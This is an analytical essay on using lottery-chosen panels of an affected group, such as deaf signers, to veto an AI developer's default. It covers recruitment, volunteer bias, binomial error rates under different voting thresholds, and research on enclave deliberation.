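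Organizers guard against dropouts by choosing alternates in advance. Some pick a second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues wrote a program that estimates each panelist's chance of dropping out, simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts, and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas across all of them. In simulations based on three US assemblies, where the program knew the true dropout rates, it needed only half as many alternates as panelists to do as well as an organizer who could wait to see who was missing and then choose replacements from the entire pool. Its forecasts of real dropouts were far off for two of the three assemblies.

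The program picks alternates without a lottery, which gives some volunteers a route to a seat that others never have. Assos and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest drawing lots among several sets of alternates that are nearly as good as the best one. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes another approach, choosing a first panel that will still be balanced after losing some members.

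### 1.5 million invitations

This system depends on finding enough volunteers, which is very difficult when only a small part of the population is eligible. Suppose, for illustration, that a group makes up 1% of the population, 3% of the members who receive an invitation volunteer, and the organizer wants a pool of 450 volunteers for 45 seats. The invitations must then reach 15,000 members, which means sending them to 1.5 million people.

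The assumptions are realistic. The ten assemblies that LEXIMIN's designers examined had two to 16 volunteers per seat, and about half had ten or more. The response rate for Climate Assembly UK was 2.9%, and the researchers who studied it put the usual range at 2 to 5%. Bürgerrat's *How sortition works* describes a German national assembly whose organizers also planned for 3%. The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* reports much higher rates, averaging 15% and ranging from 4% to 30%. The two sets of figures may not measure the same thing, and a careful organizer would plan for the lower rates.

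About one in 800 people in the UK is a Deaf signer. The table shows how many people the organizers would have to invite to get 450 volunteers.

| Who receives the invitations | 3% of members volunteer | 15% of members volunteer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole population, group is 1% of it | 1.5 million | 300,000 |
| Whole population, group is one in 800 | 12 million | 2.4 million |
| Only members of the group, from a complete list | 15,000 | 3,000 |

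One letter can reach a household of two or more, so perhaps half as many letters would be needed. Even so, an organizer would be writing to about one person in six in the UK to fill 45 seats. Letters would also work worst for signers who find written English difficult, and they may be the ones who most need an interpreter.

For larger groups, the usual method is expensive but possible. If a fifth of the population belongs to the group, 75,000 invitations are enough at a 3% response rate.

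### Lists, organizations, friends and platforms

The most direct substitute for a membership list is a list of the people who use a service. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė describe how Yarra Valley Water, an Australian public water company, recruited a citizens' jury on its five-year plan from its customers in 2017. The organizers emailed 240,000 customers, about a third of the total. To reach people with little or no internet access, they also posted letters to 5,000 addresses drawn from the full customer database. They then drew 35 jurors from those who answered, balancing them by gender, age, location and whether they owned or rented their homes.

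Every service list misses people who do not use the service, and may miss people the service has treated badly. Drawing an equal-chance sample is straightforward in the Nordic countries because they have central population registers, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025). But a register only helps if it records the trait that defines the group, and few would record which sign language a person uses.

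Organizations can recruit quickly and already have their members' trust. Local organizations helped to choose the Malian farmers, and a charity's network supplied the volunteers for the British jury on embryo editing. But the panel will lean toward people who already belong to an organization. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite research showing that open calls attract people who are older, male, affluent, well-educated and urban, and they warn that advocacy groups tend to dominate. This is a serious problem for a panel meant to give a verdict independent of the group's organizations. If the national deaf association supplies the volunteers, the panel will probably agree with it more often than deaf signers in general do.

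Respondent-driven sampling finds members of a group through their friendships. Health researchers developed it for groups such as sex workers and people who inject drugs. *Respondent Driven Sampling* describes the procedure. Researchers choose a few members, called seeds, by convenience and usually give each one three coupons to pass to other members they know. Each recruit who takes part receives coupons too, and the process continues in waves until the sample is large enough. Researchers pay participants for taking part and again for each person they recruit.

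People with many contacts are more likely to get a coupon, so researchers give their answers less weight. A panel's organizer could apply the same correction in the second draw. If one signer knows 50 other signers and another knows five, the first is roughly ten times as likely to receive a coupon, so the organizer would give the first a tenth of the second's chance of a seat. The correction relies on people knowing how many contacts they have, and they often misjudge it.

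The correction also leaves a lot of uncertainty. *HIV Research with Men Who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites simulations on 85 real networks of sex workers and drug users, in which the variance of the results was typically five to ten times that of a simple random sample. At that rate, a pool of 450 recruited through friends gives about as much information about the group as 45 to 90 people drawn at random. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* reports that the usual formulas understate this uncertainty "massively". The method may suit signers better than most groups because many of them know each other, but it would tend to miss isolated signers and could fill the panel with friends. The German organizers were worried enough about friends and relatives to avoid inviting more than 2% of any town's population, whereas inviting 15,000 of the UK's 87,000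 signers would mean inviting 17% of them.

The last substitute is to let people identify themselves on a platform. An AI developer could ask all its users whether they belong to the group and invite those who say yes. This costs little and reaches people who have used the system, but it leaves out everyone who avoids the system or gave up on it, and they may have the strongest reasons to object. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia warn that recruiting a panel on AI regulation from applicants who know about technology would favor young and educated people. An invitation inside an app would probably do something similar. Users can also lie, and a paid seat with a binding vote gives them a reason to. A five-minute conversation in BSL can confirm that someone is a signer, but there is no decent way to test someone's sexual orientation or immigration history. Outsiders might also join the pool to sway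 the verdict, which is a problem of capture.

### People who do not want to be on a list

Some groups have no list because their members do not want one. *Whither RDS?*, a study of recruiting marijuana users, links the lack of a list to sample from to the group's small size, fear of stigma and reluctance to share information with outsiders. An AI assistant's rule on how much to say about drug doses, for example, could matter more to people who use illegal drugs than to anyone else. A register of volunteers for a panel on that rule would list people who had admitted to a crime. Police could demand the register, and an employer or a former partner might pay for it.

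Despite their statistical defects, referral chains have an advantage here because a coupon can carry a number instead of a name and comes from somebody the recipient already trusts. But a panel has to meet for days, so its members would at least see each other. They could work online under assumed names, though it would then be harder to judge whether a juror is sincere, or even a member of the group.

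Less sensitive lists carry risks too. A list of deaf signers is health information, and fraudsters could use it to find people who cannot easily check a story by phone. The safest arrangement is for the list's holder to send the invitations, so that the organizers learn only the names of people who reply. The German registration offices instead passed the addresses to the organizers.

Secrecy also makes the lottery harder to check. Organizers can publish code numbers for everyone in the pool and hold the draw in public, but outsiders cannot tell whether the people behind the numbers belong to the group. Doubts about a few members can spread to the whole panel. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia report that an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly from his own contacts, and opponents of its recommendations then questioned whether the whole assembly was biased.

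### The hospital panel

Hospital records are the best starting point for drawing a panel on the on-screen signer. The signer appears by default for any patient whose record shows that they sign, so the records already list the people affected. Few AI defaults have such a list. The hospitals could send the invitation themselves, as a signed video with a short written text, so the organizers would not see anyone's record.

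The records have large gaps, though. In the survey of people in England with hearing loss, 70% said the health service had never asked about their communication needs. If, as a very rough assumption, the records identify only three in ten of England's 73,000 signers, they cover about 22,000 people. Inviting all of them at a 3% response rate would produce about 660 volunteers, enough for 45 seats. But the other 51,000 signers, many of whom the health service has neglected, would have no chance of a seat.

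The organizers would therefore need a second way to reach people, just as Yarra Valley Water posted letters to customers without email. Deaf clubs, charities and a modest number of coupons could reach signers whom the records miss. Organizers should record how each volunteer was recruited and set a quota for each route. For example, limiting people recruited through organizations to 15 of the 45 seats would keep the national association's members from filling the panel. The number is a matter of judgment, but the organizers should publish it before the draw.

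### The people who do not volunteer

Even a complete list would not make the panel a random sample of the group, because if only 3% of the people invited respond, the other 97% never enter the second draw. Suppose deaf signers are evenly split on the hospital default, but 4% of its opponents volunteer and only 2% of its supporters do. The overall response is still 3%, but two thirds of the pool are opponents, and a panel of 45 will on average contain 30 of them. Quotas for age and region will hardly help unless opinion closely follows age or region. A bigger panel reduces ordinary sampling error but not this bias.

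A quota for opinion would fix this only if somebody knew how opinion was divided across the whole group, and nobody knows that for a new AI default. A quota can also fail because too few people with a particular opinion volunteer. Climate Assembly UK asked people how concerned they were about climate change. National survey figures implied that six or seven of its 110 seats should go to people who were not concerned at all, but the pool of 1,715 volunteers included only four. Such people had volunteered about one twenty-fifth as often as the average person who got a letter.

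Organizers can narrow the gap by making it easier to say yes. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite evidence that payment brings in young people and people on low incomes. For a panel of signers, organizers could also offer travel, childcare and meetings in sign language from the start.

Organizers can also measure how much of the gap remains. They normally learn nothing about the people who turn them down, and Flanigan and Gupta's team had to estimate who declines by comparing the pool with a general population survey. No such survey is likely to exist for a small group. But organizers could use the invitation to ask everyone, including those who do not want to serve, whether the on-screen signer should stay on by default. Many more people will answer one question than will give up several days. If 40% of those who decline want to keep the default and only 20% of the volunteers do, the organizers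 have enough evidence to set a quota for opinion before the draw. They still would not know what the people who ignored the letter think.

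## How often would a panel's verdict match the group's?

If a large majority of the group agrees, a panel of 45 almost always reaches the same verdict. If the group splits 55 to 45, the panel gets it wrong about one time in four, even if the lottery is perfectly random and nobody refuses to serve. A panel of 150 still gets it wrong about one time in eight. Nobody can do the same calculation for leaders, so there is weaker evidence for comparing panels with them.

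### What counts as a match

A panel's verdict should not be expected to match a survey of what deaf signers think of the on-screen interpreter today, because panelists spend days hearing witnesses and some change their minds. A better comparison is with what the group would decide if all its members had heard and discussed the same evidence. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, call a match with that decision "output representativeness". They distinguish it from input representativeness, which is how closely panelists' views resemble the population's before the hearings start.

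Nobody can directly observe what the whole group would decide after attending the hearings, because the whole group never attends them. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose argument Spada and Peixoto summarize, thinks a panel therefore cannot claim to represent anyone, because panelists who have changed their minds no longer share the views of the people outside the room. Defenders of mini-publics reply that the panels were never meant to reproduce raw opinion. Lafont's objection matters more for a veto than for advice, because a veto binds signers to an opinion they may not hold, on the grounds that they probably would hold it if they had attended.

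*A theory of sortition, part 2 of 2*, an essay on a blog about choosing decision-makers by lot, tries to avoid the hypothetical. It argues that a small group of equals can usually look after its own interests, and that a random sample's interests are typical of the group it came from, so what suits most of the sample will probably suit most of the group. The essay also proposes having a second body chosen by lot judge whether the decisions served the population. A reader objected that interests do not determine policy. Patients with the same disease all want to recover, but a sample of them might vote for treatment with leeches. The objection seems right. Two signers can both want to understand their doctor and disagree about whether a screen will help, so it still matters whether the panel judges the evidence as the whole group would.

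### The calculation

Suppose 55% of signers would vote to block the default after hearing the evidence, and a lottery picks panelists from all signers with equal chances. Each seat then has a 55% chance of going to someone who favors blocking. On a three-person panel, the chance that all three favor blocking is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 41%, where the 3 counts the seats the dissenter could hold. The panel's majority therefore votes to block about 57% of the time and differs from the group's verdict about 43% of the time.

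The same reasoning works for any panel size. Under the binomial distribution, the chance that exactly k of n panelists favor blocking is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where p is the share of the group that favors blocking and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding up the chances for every k from 0 to 22 shows that a panel of 45 fails to block 24.9% of the time when p is 55%.

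| Share of the group on the larger side | Panel of 25 | Panel of 45 | Panel of 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 31% | 25% | 13% |
| 60% | 15% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The percentages are the chances that a simple-majority vote gives the wrong verdict when the larger side of the group wants to block. A 75–75 tie in a panel of 150 counts as a wrong verdict because it leaves the default in place.

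Spada and Peixoto describe the problem as a margin of error. The median mini-public in the OECD's database has 40 participants. If 60% of a population supports a policy, 95% of random samples of 40 will show support between 45% and 75%. A margin of about five points requires more than 370 people. Robert Dahl, the political theorist who proposed a lottery-chosen "minipopulus" in 1970, suggested about a thousand members. If a group were split 55–45, a panel of that size would contradict the group's majority less than once in a thousand draws.

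Even Dahl's panel of a thousand would reach the wrong verdict about 27% of the time in a group split 51 to 49. That verdict would go against 51% of the group instead of 49%, so if members have similar stakes, the panel errs most often where its errors matter least. But votes do not measure how much people care. If the 49% would lose their only interpreter and the 51% would lose a convenience, the majority's verdict is a poor answer even when the panel matches it.

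### Does a bigger group need a bigger panel?

The size of the group has little effect on how often the panel's verdict matches the group's. The binomial formula doesn't include it, and drawing 45 people from 87,000 gives practically the same error as drawing 45 from a million. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for more complicated decisions, such as dividing a budget among several projects. The panel size needed for those decisions depends on the number of projects and the accuracy required, but not on the population. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many panelists.

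Brustle and colleagues' results are more encouraging about very bad decisions. In one, a panel chooses a point, such as the site of a hospital, that everybody wants near them. Reducing the risk of a choice far worse than the best one by a factor of ten takes a fixed number of extra members, rather than ten times as many. What this means for a real panel is limited, because Brustle and colleagues assume that a lottery draws directly from the whole population, with no refusals, and that the panel picks what is best for its own members.

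A veto is a yes-or-no decision, so the simple calculation applies. For a group split 55 to 45, a developer would need about 270 panelists to keep the chance that the panel's verdict differs from the majority's below 5%. At ten volunteers a seat, that means 2,700 volunteers, about four times as many as might come from the hospitals' records.

A larger panel also leaves each member less time to speak. *Informing reform*, an article on Scottish legal professionals' views of their system, describes an experiment by Ormston and colleagues with mock criminal juries. Members of 12-person juries participated more in the discussion than members of 15-person juries and were more likely to change their minds. If three extra people can make a difference, a panel of 150 will have to do most of its talking in small groups.

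### Who is missing from the room

A panel can reach the majority's verdict and still contain nobody from a minority within the group. Suppose deafblind signers made up 5% of all signers. Each of the 45 seats would then have a 95% chance of going to somebody else, so the chance of a panel with no deafblind members would be 0.95^45, or about 10%. In about another 24% of draws, the panel would have exactly one deafblind member, who would have to speak for all deafblind signers.

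A quota fixes this for any subgroup the organizers think of in advance, but it cannot cover every combination of traits. Spada and Peixoto give an example with four traits, such as age and income, each divided into five equal groups, plus two genders. Seating one person for every combination would take 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 seats. Organizers with about 50 seats usually guarantee balance on combinations of two or three traits and adjust the others loosely.

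Two deafblind members out of 45 will rarely decide a vote. They contribute mostly through what they can tell the other 43. Spada and Peixoto describe a panel that leaves out the one kind of person whose argument would have persuaded everyone. The panel votes overwhelmingly for the wrong option, and nobody could tell from the size of the majority that an argument was missing.

### Two-thirds, or 80%

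The following table shows how often a panel of 45 would block the on-screen signer under three voting rules.

| Share of the group in favor of blocking | More than half (23 votes) | Two-thirds (30 votes) | 80% (36 votes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 25% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 55% | 75% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 91% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 75% | 9% |
| 80% | practically always | 99% | 59% |

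A two-thirds rule nearly eliminates mistaken vetoes. If 45% of signers want to block, the panel blocks about once in 360 draws instead of once in four. But a group in which 55% want to block rarely gets its veto, and one in which 70% do fails to get it a quarter of the time. A bigger panel does not help the 55% group. With 150 members and a threshold of 100 votes, that group would block only about 0.3% of the time, because a larger sample tends to be closer to the group's actual split, which is below two-thirds.

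Kyle Redman, who designs and runs mini-publics, defends the 80% rule in *How representative is it really?*, a correspondence with Spada and Peixoto. He argues that such a high threshold reduces the worry that a small, variable sample could dramatically change the result. His argument holds when the panel reaches 80%. If signers were evenly divided, a random panel of 45 would produce at least 36 votes for blocking about once in 30,000 draws. But a vote below 80% is very weak evidence of the group's view, since a panel drawn from a group 80% in favor of blocking would still fall short 41% of the time.

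Spada and Peixoto reply that high thresholds favor the status quo and may discourage members of minorities from taking part. They also think that a voting rule cannot repair a panel whose membership was wrong from the start, because the membership affects how everyone ends up voting. Some evidence suggests that the rule itself affects the discussion. In the mock-jury experiment, jurors who needed only a simple majority were more likely to favor a guilty verdict than jurors who had to be unanimous, but the difference was significant only after deliberation. Juries that had to be unanimous also took longer. The binomial table assumes that people vote the same way under every rule, so it probably misses part of a threshold's effect.

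### Which mistake is worse?

A panel can block a default that most informed signers would keep, which takes something useful from people like the patient at the small hospital, or it can keep a default that most of them would block, which leaves the group with the harm the veto was meant to prevent. Under a simple majority rule, the two mistakes are equally likely when the group's majority is the same size in both cases.

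The case for a high bar to blocking is that a veto overrides other members of the group, who did not choose the panel. But the developer already has a considerable advantage, since it designs the default and can launch it before anyone objects. It can also recover from a mistaken veto by returning with a modified version. A mistaken approval may be harder to undo. If hospitals stop booking interpreters for two years, some interpreters will find other work and be unavailable when a later panel changes its mind.

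For the hospital default, these considerations favor a simple majority, with a larger panel to reduce errors of both kinds. A higher threshold would be better if blocking did irreparable harm. For example, a default that alerts a doctor when a patient's signing suggests a stroke should probably stay on unless well over half of the panel wants it off.

### Three panels of 45 or one of 135?

In *What Should Sortition Actually Be Used For?*, Tuttle proposes giving important questions to several independent panels at once, each small enough to hold its members' attention. He treats unexpected disagreement between panels as a sign that something went wrong earlier in the process.

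Splitting a panel into smaller ones does not make it a more accurate sample of the group. If 55% of the group favors blocking, a single panel of 135 reaches the wrong verdict 12% of the time. Three panels of 45 have the same error rate if organizers add up all 135 votes, and a slightly higher one, 16%, if each panel casts one vote and two out of three decide.

The case for splitting one panel into several smaller ones depends on panelists influencing each other. A persuasive speaker or a bad afternoon can sway a whole room, and the effect does not shrink as the room gets bigger. Spada and Peixoto compare mini-publics to clinics in a medical trial, where adding clinics usually improves the estimate more than adding patients to each clinic. Suppose, for illustration, that discussion randomly raises or lowers each room's support for blocking, typically by about ten percentage points. A single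 panel of 135 would then get the verdict wrong about 32% of the time, and three panels of 45 with pooled votes about 24%.

Tuttle's longer paper combines the three panels' votes. This is essential because, if any one panel could block the default alone, each extra panel would add another chance of a mistaken veto. In a group where only 45% want to block, the chance of a veto would rise from 25% with one panel to 58% with three.

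Panels may disagree because the group is closely divided or because their proceedings differed, and the vote counts help to show which. When the group is split 55 to 45, three panels of 45 fail to reach the same verdict 56% of the time through chance alone. When it is split 70 to 30, that happens less than 1% of the time. A closely divided group would therefore produce verdicts like 24–21, 21–24 and 25–20. Two panels from a 55–45 group will differ by ten or more votes less than 5% of the time, so results of 35–10 and 18–27 would suggest that the panels' proceedings differed.

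van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, ran something close to this experiment. They held two five-day juries of 18 people each in Manchester and Coventry, with the same program, witnesses and facilitators. Jurors compared three imaginary AI systems. The most accurate gave no explanation of its decisions, and the least accurate gave a full one. The jurors voted on which system to use for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, hiring, and criminal justice.

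The two juries voted similarly on three of the four uses. In the medical cases, 31 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system for strokes and 33 chose it for kidneys, and with majorities that large even small panels should agree. On hiring, the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the one in the middle. A company that had asked only the Coventry jury would have thought it had a clear mandate. If the same 36 votes had been split between the two juries at random, a gap that wide would have appeared about 2% of the time. But it was the widest gap among four questions, so chance remains a plausible explanation. A real difference between the two cities is also plausible, and two juries are too few to tell which explanation is right.

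Spada and Peixoto know of no design that has combined several independent mini-publics, although van der Veer and colleagues added up the votes of their two juries. Spada and Peixoto think combining works best when every panel chooses among the same fixed options, which suits a veto. Combining would work much less well if the panels also wrote recommendations, because each would write different ones.

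Comparing parallel panels cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make. Three panels may all be wrong if they hear the same misleading engineer or are drawn from the same skewed pool. For signers, recruiting ten volunteers for each of 135 seats would also take 1,350 people, but the hospital records might supply only 660.

### What the lottery model leaves out

None of these percentages account for volunteer bias. If the bias is large enough to reverse the majority in the pool, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Suppose 45% of signers want to block the default and are one and a half times as likely to volunteer as the rest. They will make up 55% of the pool, so a panel of 45 will wrongly block the default about 75% of the time, and a panel of 150 about 88% of the time.

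The model also omits the possibility that discussion pushes every panel in the same direction, which pooling several panels would not correct. The percentages are therefore best read as the error that remains when everything else goes well. A real panel could do better than the table if its quotas happened to track opinion closely, but nobody could rely on that before the draw.

Spada and Peixoto conclude that organizers should stop defending mini-publics as representative and should point instead to the people whom other processes leave out. In Vancouver in 2014, after an urban planning process had failed to attract renters, organizers of a new assembly reserved places for them. A panel of deaf signers fits this description well, because a vote of the whole population would ignore them. The argument explains why signers should have a say about hospital interpreting, but letting a majority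 of 45 signers overrule the rest still requires a reasonable basis for thinking the panel matches the group.

### Are leaders closer to the group?

To be the better choice, a panel needs only to match the group's informed majority more often than the alternatives do. Under ideal conditions, a panel of 45 matches it 75% of the time in a group split 55 to 45, and 91% of the time in a group split 60 to 40. To be as good a choice, officers of a national association would have to match the majority at least that often on equally close questions.

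Nobody can use the number of officers to calculate how often their verdict would match the group's, because members did not pick them at random. Members usually elect an officer for a whole program of work, so a candidate who has done a lot for deaf schools can win easily while holding a minority view on AI interpreters. The officers' errors would also tend to repeat, because the same board may lean the same way every time. With a new lottery for each decision, chance errors fall in different directions. Members can at least learn which way a board leans and vote for somebody else.

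The best evidence would come from asking an association's officers and a random sample of its members the same question. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison of deaf signers' views about on-screen interpreters, so a claim that their leaders are out of touch would be a guess. Leaders can share their members' view and still misjudge what members think, as the Malian peasant leaders did when they feared that the farmers' jury would accept GM cotton. This matters when a developer phones the association to ask how deaf people will react.

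Even a well-measured gap would not prove that leaders represent their members badly. Officers may have spent 20 years watching hospitals replace interpreters with cheaper arrangements, and may remember promises that hospitals broke. A member who likes the new screen may not know this history. If the goal is to find out what members would decide after hearing the evidence, the officers' views could be a better guide than a survey of members. A random sample of 45 signers would have a lot of experience of hospitals, but would probably know less than the officers about contracts, budgets and earlier campaigns.

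A panel can help test this defense of leaders. Organizers could ask panelists for their view before the hearings and again at the end, and let the association's officers testify with everyone else. If panelists move toward the association's position once they know the history, the officers probably hold the view their members would reach with the same knowledge. If panelists still disagree after hearing the whole case, the officers' view probably differs from the group's. A good speaker could mislead one panel, so the result would be more convincing if two or three panels moved the same way.

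A British project on the use of National Health Service data in 2019 and 2020 divided the work in a similar way. According to Connected by Data's *Citizens' Jury*, three round tables with patient advocacy groups helped shape the questions and materials, three citizens' juries deliberated on them, and a nationally representative online survey of 2,000 people then checked the findings. The advocacy groups contributed their knowledge but did not cast the deciding votes. Surveying signers in this way would be difficult for the same reason as the lottery.

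## What happens when members of one group deliberate only with each other?

People who deliberate only with members of their own group learn about as much as people in mixed groups. If they have balanced information, ground rules and a moderator, their opinions usually do not become much more extreme. But the best experiments asked people for private opinions, while a panel with a veto has to reach a verdict together, which could change how its members argue. Some members will also talk far more than others, even when they all belong to the same group.

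The lottery's error rates leave out all of these effects.

### Sunstein's warning

Political theorists use the term enclave deliberation for discussion only among people who share an outlook or a social position. Its best-known critic, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, warns of group polarization, the tendency of discussion among like-minded people to push them further in the direction they already leaned.

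Suppose 35 of 45 panelists arrive disliking the on-screen signer. Most of the arguments they hear will be against it, so somebody who came with one reason to dislike it may leave with five. Panelists also care what the others think of them, so some of the ten who like it will keep quiet, and some who mildly dislike it will talk as if they hated it. Either effect can turn the panel further against the on-screen signer before anyone has heard a good case for it.

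Mistakes can spread in the same way. If several panelists wrongly believe that the system stores video of patients, and nobody in the room knows otherwise, they become more confident each time someone repeats it.

Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, defend enclaves but report that polarization is most likely when members see themselves as sharing an identity, when the discussion draws attention to that identity, and when the group meets regularly and hears no competing views. A panel of signers, recruited because they sign and asked to decide a question about signing, meets the first two conditions. Its organizers can control how often it meets and whether it hears competing views.

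A more extreme view is not always a worse one. Sunstein accepts this, and Karpowitz and colleagues give the example of calls to abolish slavery in the United States in the early 1800s, which most people at the time thought extreme. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) also argue against treating moderation as good and polarization as suspicious. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, they found that people who polarized had much the same social, cognitive and emotional profiles as those who moderated. If a panel learns that hospitals elsewhere stopped booking interpreters as soon as the screens arrived, a sharp move against the default might be the right response. A shift is worrying when panelists move because they fear disapproval or have heard only half the evidence.

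### The case for talking without outsiders

Karpowitz and colleagues start from mixed groups, where people with more education and higher status tend to speak more, and appeals to the common good can hide the interests of whoever is dominant. On a mixed jury considering the hospital default, a hearing juror who says cheaper interpreting benefits everyone might sound impartial, while a signer who describes her own appointments might sound self-interested.

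Some argue that members of a group can speak more freely among themselves, discover interests they share, and work out arguments that would not otherwise have come up. Members may also find it safer to change their minds, because nobody is asking them to defend the group against a majority of outsiders. For example, a signer who rather likes the screen might say so more easily to other signers than to a hearing audience. But she might also find it harder, since the disapproval she fears may be that of other signers.

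*Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) describes three ways people can be at a disadvantage in a discussion. The political system may have excluded them for a long time, they may be in a weak position on the particular issue, or the discussion itself may be hard for them, for example because it is in a second language. Signers on a mostly hearing jury about hospital interpreting could face all three.

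Sunstein agrees with part of this. He notes that low-status people are often quiet in mixed groups, and that some ideas need a period of isolation to develop. Defenders of enclaves do not want the isolation to last. Karpowitz and colleagues offer "two cheers" for enclaves, and want them to come between earlier and later contact with the wider policy world. Abdullah and colleagues treat them as one stage in a larger conversation.

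When a panel only advises, the later stage mostly happens without anyone arranging it, because officials, companies and other citizens argue over the advice before anyone acts on it. A binding veto ends the argument, at least until the developer makes a new proposal. The defenders' case therefore applies to a panel with a veto only if outsiders get a serious hearing before the vote.

### Sharing a position, sharing an opinion

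Karpowitz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of enclave that people often confuse. Members of an enclave may share an opinion, a relationship to the issue, or an identity. On immigration, for instance, a group might consist of people who all favor more of it, of lawyers who handle immigration cases but may disagree with each other about almost everything, or of Mexican-Americans.

Abdullah and colleagues think a shared position is the best basis for an enclave in most cases. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people in similar positions start from similar questions and experiences without reaching the same conclusions. Young's example was the *Pittsburgh Courier*, a newspaper for African-Americans that covers the news from a recognizably African-American perspective but publishes opinions ranging from libertarian to socialist.

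A lottery among signers selects people by their position. If the group is split 55 to 45 on the hospital default, a panel of 45 will on average have about 20 members on the smaller side, which makes it very different from the like-minded groups Sunstein worries about. If 90% of signers agree, the panel will have four or five dissenters and will in practice be a like-minded group. That is most dangerous if the 90% have a fact wrong.

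Recruitment can produce a panel whose members share an opinion as well as a situation, for example if the national association supplies all the volunteers. Many signers also strongly identify as members of a community with its own language, and a proposal to replace interpreters with a machine is more likely to bring that identity to mind than a question about hospital parking.

### Experiments in Finland

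In spring 2012, researchers in Finland tested whether like-minded people polarize when they follow the usual rules of a mini-public. They sent a questionnaire about immigration to 12,000 randomly chosen adults around the city of Turku, scored the answers from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive), and dropped people near the middle. They then randomly assigned 207 participants to 15 like-minded groups, ten permissive and five restrictive, or to 11 mixed groups with four people from each side. Each group received a short factual briefing and written rules about giving reasons and respecting other opinions, then talked for a little over three hours with a trained moderator. A control group of 369 people only filled in the surveys.

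| Participants' starting view | Setting | Average change on the 14-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrictive | Mixed group | 1.8 points more permissive |
| Restrictive | Like-minded group | 0.67 more permissive |
| Restrictive | Surveys only | 0.49 more permissive |
| Permissive | Mixed group | No significant change |
| Permissive | Like-minded group | Slightly more permissive |
| Permissive | Surveys only | 0.51 less permissive |

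The restrictive groups became 0.67 points more tolerant instead of polarizing, even though they had no permissive members. But people with restrictive views in the control group moved almost as far without any discussion, so talking may account for only about 0.2 points of that shift. Three weeks later the restrictive groups had moved 1.1 points in total. It is hard to say how much of that came from the discussion because the researchers did not survey the control group again.

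The permissive groups did polarize a little, and the effect looks larger when compared with the control group. Permissive people who only filled in surveys moved half a point toward the middle, while those who talked among themselves moved away from it. Among those who talked, only the people who had learned little during the day became more extreme, which fits Sunstein's suspicion that polarization and ignorance go together.

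Like-minded groups learned about as much as mixed ones. Across all participants, the share of correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%. But mixed groups changed more minds. Of the 44 participants in mixed groups who started with restrictive views, 14 held permissive views by the end of the day, compared with six of the 42 in like-minded groups.

Nobody told the Finnish participants that everyone in their group leaned the same way, so they may have argued as if an opponent might be listening. But members of a panel of signers would know that they were all signers, and would soon find out how the others felt about the screen. The general drift toward tolerance may also have come from people feeling that tolerant answers were the respectable ones, though the surveys were anonymous. On a panel of signers, the respectable answer might be to defend human interpreters.

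In another Finnish experiment, 187 Finnish speakers discussed the status of Swedish, the country's minority language, in groups of people who agreed with each other. Some groups had discussion rules and a facilitator, while others just talked. Those that just talked tended to polarize, and the rules and facilitation reduced the effect. The participants belonged to the majority, so the experiment does not show how a linguistic minority would discuss its own language.

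Mixed groups with a good format show no general tendency to polarize. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 21 Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public reads balanced material, talks in small moderated groups, questions experts, and answers the same confidential questionnaire before and after. The study followed 372 small groups across several issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. Groups moved toward the nearer extreme in 45% of the combinations, and the average movement was only about 0.02 toward the middle on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the groups were random mixtures, this is evidence about the format rather than about enclaves.

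### Twelve people in Silicon Valley

The closest study to a panel from an affected group is Karpowitz and colleagues' own. In October 2006 two centers at Santa Clara University ran a consensus conference, a Danish format in which a small panel questions experts and then writes recommendations that every member can accept. The subject was a wireless broadband network that more than 40 Silicon Valley cities were planning. All 12 panelists belonged to groups with low rates of home broadband, such as low-income people, older people and people with disabilities. They met over three weekends and questioned 11 experts at a public hearing.

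The organizers sent applications to about 80 social service agencies and community organizations and chose panelists from the 95 people who applied, rather than drawing lots. They turned away anyone who worked for or belonged to an organization that had taken a public position on the network, which was a simple way to keep advocates' positions out of the panel. A comparison group of 15 similar people answered surveys but did not deliberate.

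Before the conference, no panelist could say where the United States ranked among wealthy countries in broadband subscribers. A month afterwards, three quarters could, while the comparison group had hardly changed. Panelists also came to trust other people somewhat more, although this result is shaky because there were so few people. They added two subjects that the briefing paper had left out, users' privacy and the public's role in planning the network, which gives some support to the claim that an enclave can produce its own arguments.

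The panelists also became more aware of disagreement. After the first weekend, many could not name anything they disagreed about, but after the last, all 12 could. Their longest argument was about whether poor households should get free service. Some panelists feared that people would not value a free service or that it would be worse, but a minority would not give up the idea. The panel settled on a compromise that does not look like groupthink, a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price one.

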